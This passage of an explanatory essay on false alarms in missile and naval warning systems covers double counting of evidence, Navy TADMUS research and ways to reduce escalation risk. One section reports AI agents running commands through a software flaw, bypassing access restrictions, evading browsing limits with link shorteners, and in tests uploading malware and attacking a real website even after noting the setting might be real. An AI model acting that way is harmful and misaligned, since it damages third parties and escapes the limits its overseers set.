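Combining those scores carelessly would have made a false alarm look like a near-certain attack. Suppose a program trained on a balanced set had given each of the five reflections a score of 99%. If another program treated the scores as independent, it would multiply the odds by 99 five times, or by about 9.5 billion. That would raise even the prior for a calm period, 1 in 10 million, to a 99.9% chance of attack. Because all five reflections had the same cause, the correct multiplier was closer to 99, which gives a chance of about 0.001%.

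Engineers could avoid this by training a program on whole attacks, with the number of missiles as one of the inputs. The program would then reproduce Petrov's reasoning, so it could also dismiss a real attack that was small. A language model trained on each side's publications about nuclear strategy might flag that five missiles make little military sense, even if nobody had instructed it to consider the number.

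It may not act on that observation, however. In July and September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed incidents from tests of its models' hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Another model attacked a real company's website in four runs.

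Like a false briefing, the instructions gave the models a strong reason to read every sign of a real target as part of the exercise. Anthropic reports that the models sometimes tried to stop. When its researchers later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A model can therefore register that the evidence does not fit its briefing without changing what it does.

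These incidents are an imperfect guide to how AI would behave in a warning system. The models were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards of the released versions, while a warning system would be instructed to assess. Petrov, too, had to go against his instructions. The comparison at least suggests testing separately whether a model notices a problem and whether it acts on it.

Recognizing a false alarm sometimes depends on information as simple as the word "test". *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* found that test messages could enter a carelessly built system as real weather alerts, much the same mistake NORAD made with the training tape in 1979. If another program removed the word "test" before a model received the message, better reasoning would not help the model unless it could also check the sensors.

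### AI agents as a source of anomalies

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs and visiting websites, can also cause the strange events that a warning crew has to explain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did things nobody intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool.

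Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and informed the White House and each agency. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone mistook the actions for a foreign attack.

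A government in a crisis might blame its opponent for an AI agent's actions on a computer, though this and what follows are conjecture. The computer would have to matter to the country's defence or be connected to something that did. A form on a public website would hardly qualify, but a command run on a server that carried warning data might. Investigators would also need a reason to suspect the opponent, which they might have if the agent belonged to a company in the rival country or if they could not tell whose it was.

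The intrusion would have to arrive when officers already expected an attack on their networks, and the explanation would have to come too late. Anthropic found its earlier incidents by searching hundreds of millions of records of its models' work, which nobody could do in the minutes that a missile alert allows. Even after finding the cause, the company would have to reach the right officials in a hostile government and convince them.

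Finally, the rules or the officers would have to treat an unexplained intrusion as a sign of attack, as NORAD reportedly treated unexplained sensor failures. In the earlier example, an unexplained outage in a crisis meant a 5% chance of attack. If stray AI agents made harmless outages ten times as common, that chance would fall to 0.5%. Officers who still assumed 5% would overestimate the danger tenfold.

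The known cases would have been fairly easy to recognise as accidents once somebody had the records. Each incident disclosed in July and September involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. A planned attack on a warning system would probably involve both coordination and concealment. But a defender would at first see the intrusion without the records, and an attacker who knew that such accidents happened could try to make a real attack look like one.

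## Ways to limit the effect of tension on judgement

A crisis can make an attack more likely, so telling crews to ignore the crisis would make them miss real attacks. A useful remedy corrects a specific error, such as counting the same fear twice when judging a signal, and lets crews keep their justified higher estimate of the chance of attack. Most remedies have only been proposed. The US Navy has tested two, a new display and a course in critical thinking, on officers in simulators, but neither test compared a tense briefing with a calm one.

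### Reading the sensor before the news

One way to protect against double counting is to split the job between the sensor crew and an officer who has seen the intelligence. The crew reports only the likelihood ratio, and the officer supplies the prior and multiplies the two. With the illustrative sensor used earlier, the crew would report 9,500 in both a quiet week and the worst week of a crisis.

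Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, because an examiner who has seen a suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, proposes a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the smudge alone, writes down what is there, and only then looks at the suspect's print. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from an American forensic-statistics centre, describes a worksheet for applying an expanded version of this method to real cases.

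The main objection to keeping a crew ignorant of a crisis is that they will miss real attacks. In the earlier signal-detection example, the best criterion for calm periods caught 37% of attacks and the best one for a crisis caught 83%. A crew that did not know about the crisis would keep using the calm criterion and miss 46 more attacks in every hundred. The objection is strong if the crew has to answer yes or no, but much weaker if they report every doubtful reading along with its strength, because the officer with the intelligence can then apply the lower criterion. The drawback is that this officer receives more weak reports and has only minutes to read them.

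Some political news, such as word of a missile exercise, also helps operators interpret sensor readings, so somebody would have to decide in advance which news to pass on. Commanders also cannot really hide a crisis from soldiers who follow the news and have just received an order to raise their readiness level.

Following the forensic order of work may therefore be more practical than keeping operators completely unaware of the political context. An operator could record an aircraft's height, course and radio code before anyone labels the aircraft. This takes seconds, and a computer can do most of it, but it would not help a captain who has to combine all the information alone while under fire.

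Edwards's 1966 experiment is the closest thing to a test of dividing the job between people and a computer. The estimated odds of war were far higher when a computer combined students' separate judgements than when students made the estimate unaided. Dividing the job could therefore make a command more alarmed in a crisis, because it also removes people's tendency to adjust their estimates too little in response to new evidence.

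### What the Navy tested after Vincennes

After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner that its crew believed was diving, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two opposite errors, the failure to fire aboard the Stark and the decision to fire aboard the Vincennes. Making captains slower to shoot would have helped prevent the second error but made the first more likely.

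*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes research that began with observations of experienced officers using existing equipment in a simulator. Some officers kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Officers also confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Both kinds of mix-up feature in the competing explanations of the Vincennes error. Since they also happened outside combat, a simple slip of memory aboard the cruiser is more believable.

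Altitude alone often doesn't show whether an aircraft is a threat. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, as the Iranian airliner did. Knowing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending helps a crew more, but officers using the older equipment had to work that out from changing numbers.

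The TADMUS prototype put an arrow beside each track to show whether it was climbing, level or descending. One panel replayed a track's height and distance from the ship each time an officer selected the track. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe it. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume it was armed, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

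Eight expert teams each ran four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous aircraft, two with an early version of the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through, but not towards the end, when those contacts may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They spent less time asking one another for basic data such as speed and altitude.

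These results mostly concern the error made aboard Stark. There is much less evidence that the prototype would prevent an error like the one aboard Vincennes. Officers rated the panel of supporting and opposing evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues do not report the number of such attacks with and without it. Officers also spent most of their time on the quick graphic panels and found the mainly text panels harder to use. The researchers could not test the panels separately, so nobody knows how much the altitude history contributed.

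One panel used coloured squares to show how closely a track matched the profile of a known threat. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. Such a panel could easily have strengthened an expectation of attack, because an airliner leaving a military airfield also matches part of the profile.

Later work tried to combine the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they cut it to five and a half. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher drew on further Navy studies to propose guidelines for threat displays.

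### Harmless aircraft in exercises

A crew also learns from exercises how often to expect an attack. If nine out of ten approaching aircraft in training are attackers, the crew practises with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. If only one in a thousand attacks in the real operating area, those odds are about 9,000 times too high. An AI classifier trained on a balanced set of examples has the same fault.

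In the Department of Defense report on the Vincennes, Rear Admiral Fogarty proposed a change to live missile exercises. Some incoming drones would fly like airliners and send the right civilian codes while close to simulated enemies. Alternatively, aircraft playing the enemy could pretend to be airliners. Crews would have to identify the harmless aircraft while defending themselves against the others.

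Attacks would be very rare in an exercise with a realistic mix of threats and harmless contacts, and experiments on rare targets suggest that crews would start to miss them. It might be better to include many of both and tell crews that the mix is artificial. The TADMUS scenarios included ambiguous traffic, but the project did not compare crews trained with and without it, so its benefit remains an assumption.

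### Asking what else should be visible

Petrov doubted the 1983 alert because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) turned that kind of doubt into a procedure naval officers could learn. They were sceptical of asking officers for probabilities, partly because experts tend to give overconfident ones and partly because nobody can picture or plan for an aircraft that is 70% hostile.

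One training course teaches an officer who suspects an attack to start by working out the full story that would have to be true, including why this country would attack now, why it would choose this ship, how the pilot found it, and what he would be expected to do next. The officer then compares the story with the sensor data and tries to explain anything that does not fit. If the explanations become too far-fetched, the officer builds a different story. Meanwhile, the crew prepares in case the preferred story is wrong.

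The course used a real incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared at close range, flew towards an American ship, ignored radio warnings and then began to circle. The officer advising the captain thought it was hostile, but could explain the circling only by assuming its radar had broken. The captain thought it was an American aircraft with a broken radio, trying, badly, to fly the triangular pattern that identified returning friendly aircraft. He was right, but he had kept watching it and readied his weapons in case he was wrong.

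Invented figures can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the two stories seemed equally likely at first, that one attacker in 20 has a broken radar and one in ten of those would circle in plain view, and that one friendly aircraft in 20 has a broken radio and one in four of those would fly the pattern badly. The observations are then 2.5 times as likely from a friend, so the chance of a friend is about 71%. The broken equipment cancels out because it is equally common in both stories, so the captain's answer depends on which pilot would be more likely to behave so oddly. Readying the weapons was also sensible, because the chance of an attacker was still about 29%.

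To find hidden assumptions, officers imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and had to explain how the evidence could still be true. The danger is that people can explain away almost anything. When instructors said that two Iranian fighters circling in daylight were hostile, trainees soon thought of many reasons why attackers might circle. A frightened officer could defend a mistaken belief that an attack was under way in the same manner. The exercise depends heavily on officers judging honestly which explanations are plausible, and their expectations can affect that judgement too.

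Cohen and colleagues tested the course in two studies. In the first, 40 officers at a Navy school received 90 minutes of training while another 20 attended unrelated sessions. All the skills improved, though some of the gains were too small to rule out chance. The second study gave 35 officers a longer course over two weeks, with no comparison group. Every skill improved significantly, including finding evidence that conflicted with an assessment and thinking of alternatives to it.

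The tests put officers under less pressure than a real watch would. The simulation stopped while officers wrote their answers, and the questions asked directly for conflicting evidence and alternatives. An officer who can list mismatches when asked may not look for them when somebody is shouting. In an Army experiment reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that such training neither lowered officers' confidence nor made them oversensitive to new information, although people commonly worry that it causes hesitation.

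The course did not teach officers to disregard tension. In one practice scenario, most trainees held fire when Iranian F-4s approached quickly. After an Iranian boat shot at them, similar F-4s approached and most trainees chose to fire, although the rules of engagement applied in the same way both times. The instructors treated the boat's attack as legitimate evidence of Iran's intentions. It was reasonable for the trainees to become more willing to fire, but the exercise could not show whether they had adjusted by the right amount.

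Officers learned to use the procedure only when delay was safe, a mistake would be serious and the situation was unusual. Many air-defence decisions do not meet all three conditions. Experienced officers sometimes found more time by asking at what distance this enemy had fired in the past, instead of using the longest range in the manual. Missile-warning crews, who have even less time to think of questions, could write their questions in advance. The list would include how many missiles to expect, what the radars should detect by which minute, and how often a real attack would lack each sign.

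### Forces that can wait

Schelling's remedy was weapons that can survive an attack, because leaders who have them lose little by waiting an hour for better evidence. The other side knows this, so it has less reason to fear a hasty launch and less reason to launch hastily itself. A false alarm can still be just as convincing to operators, but it can do much less harm.

He distinguished between a force that has many accidents and one that is likely to turn an accident into a war. Keeping bombers in the air constantly may cause more crashes, but a government whose bombers are safely airborne is under less pressure to act on a doubtful alert. For the same reason, he thought spending on better warning competed with spending on hidden or protected weapons, which depend less on warning.

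He acknowledged that secure forces may require more weapons or spending, while people who fear accidents usually want fewer weapons. Surviving missiles are also of little use if an attack kills everyone who could order their launch. The United States and Russia have had missile submarines for decades and still keep the option of launching before enemy warheads land, so survivable forces evidently allow leaders to wait but do not ensure that they will. Such forces do not help a warship crew who think a missile is about to hit their ship.

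Submarines are also part of the problem, because missiles fired from near a coast leave almost no time to check an alert. In their 2013 model of accidental nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of moving submarines far enough away that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. They also modelled Podvig's idea that each country secretly keep its forces at lower readiness half of the time. The table gives the median annual probability of accidental war across the model's 10,000 runs.

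| Measure | If leaders might launch in calm or crisis | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move them | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers readiness half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries lower it half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving both fleets cuts the median by two-thirds in one case and nine-tenths in the other, because it leaves more time to explain alarms. The gain therefore depends on the model's assumption that an unexplained alarm counts as a sign of attack during a crisis. If that assumption is wrong, most of the benefit disappears. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to trends than to particular figures.

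The model also depends on each country believing that the other's submarines have moved away. Both countries have missiles that can be fired from far away, so neither would lose the ability to retaliate. But submarines are safe because nobody can find them, and proving where they are would weaken the force that lets leaders wait. They could also return during a crisis, when the distance matters most.

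Lowering readiness has the opposite requirement. The enemy must not be able to see when forces are unready, because it would then know when to strike. The right-hand column includes only wars that begin in a crisis, yet its figures also fall when readiness is low half the time. The model must therefore assume that leaders would leave their forces unready even in a crisis, which is hard to believe. No one has tested either measure, and the figures are calculations of what such a measure might achieve.

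### Telling the other side

Communication between governments can supply the harmless explanation that a crew lacks. Schelling suggested that after an accident, each government should be able to tell the other that it knew the event was an accident and was not preparing to attack. He also wanted a quick way for both sides to negotiate standing down together.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but it helps only if leaders choose to use it. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said in November 2024 that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time. A message denying an attack is also weak evidence by itself, because a government that had launched one would deny it too. The message is more useful if it includes something the other side can check, such as where a stray missile will land.

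Countries can notify each other of missile launches before the launches trigger an alert. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of each long-range missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. Russia took over the Soviet obligation, and when it suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. Outsiders cannot easily tell how reliably the notices now reach the crews who need them.

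A good notification system makes an unannounced launch look more like an attack. Suppose only 1% of harmless launches come without notice, while attackers never give any. The lack of a notice then multiplies the odds that a launch is an attack by 100. If one notice in ten gets lost on its way to the radar crew, as Norway's did in 1995, the correct factor is only about 9. A crew that assumes every notice arrives would overestimate the odds about elevenfold.

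Fogarty found that the Navy's radio warnings in the Gulf did not make clear which aircraft a warship was addressing. He recommended including the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed. General Crist rejected his wording because local commanders had already issued a revised warning. Clearer warnings would reassure crews when an aircraft answers, but they would also make silence more suspicious. They would probably not have saved Flight 655, because the investigators thought its pilot was too busy with take-off to monitor the emergency frequency.

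### AI alerts that show their assumptions

An AI alert could avoid some double counting by displaying the prior probability of an attack separately from the sensor evidence. Suppose the screen showed that the sensor data were 9,500 times more likely in an attack, and that the program had assumed a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack beforehand. An officer with good reason to put that chance at 1 in 10,000 could revise the final probability from 9% to 49%. The screen should also list any intelligence behind the prior, so that the officer does not count it again.

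The score should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of alerts scored at 70% turn out to be real. Engineers can check this for common events, such as drone attacks in a long war, but not for nuclear attack, so there the display should show a range. In the earlier example of an uncertain prior, the range would be about 1% to 49%. An officer who already expects war might look only at the upper end.

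TADMUS gives reason to doubt that people would read such a display in time. Its nearest equivalent was a panel of evidence and assumptions. Officers said the panel helped substantially when they had time and the data conflicted, but they mostly used the simpler graphics. A bar that moves as the officer changes the prior might work better than a list. Morrison and colleagues also found that officers wanted to overrule the system's threat assessments. If an AI system allowed this, a frightened officer could enter an inflated prior, but everyone else would see the number and could question it.

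Showing warning crews the prior and the range is still a proposal. Experimenters could test it by giving officers the same alert after either a calm or a tense briefing, and showing the prior and the range to only half of them. If the display works, a tense briefing should change those officers' estimates of the prior but not their reading of the sensor evidence.
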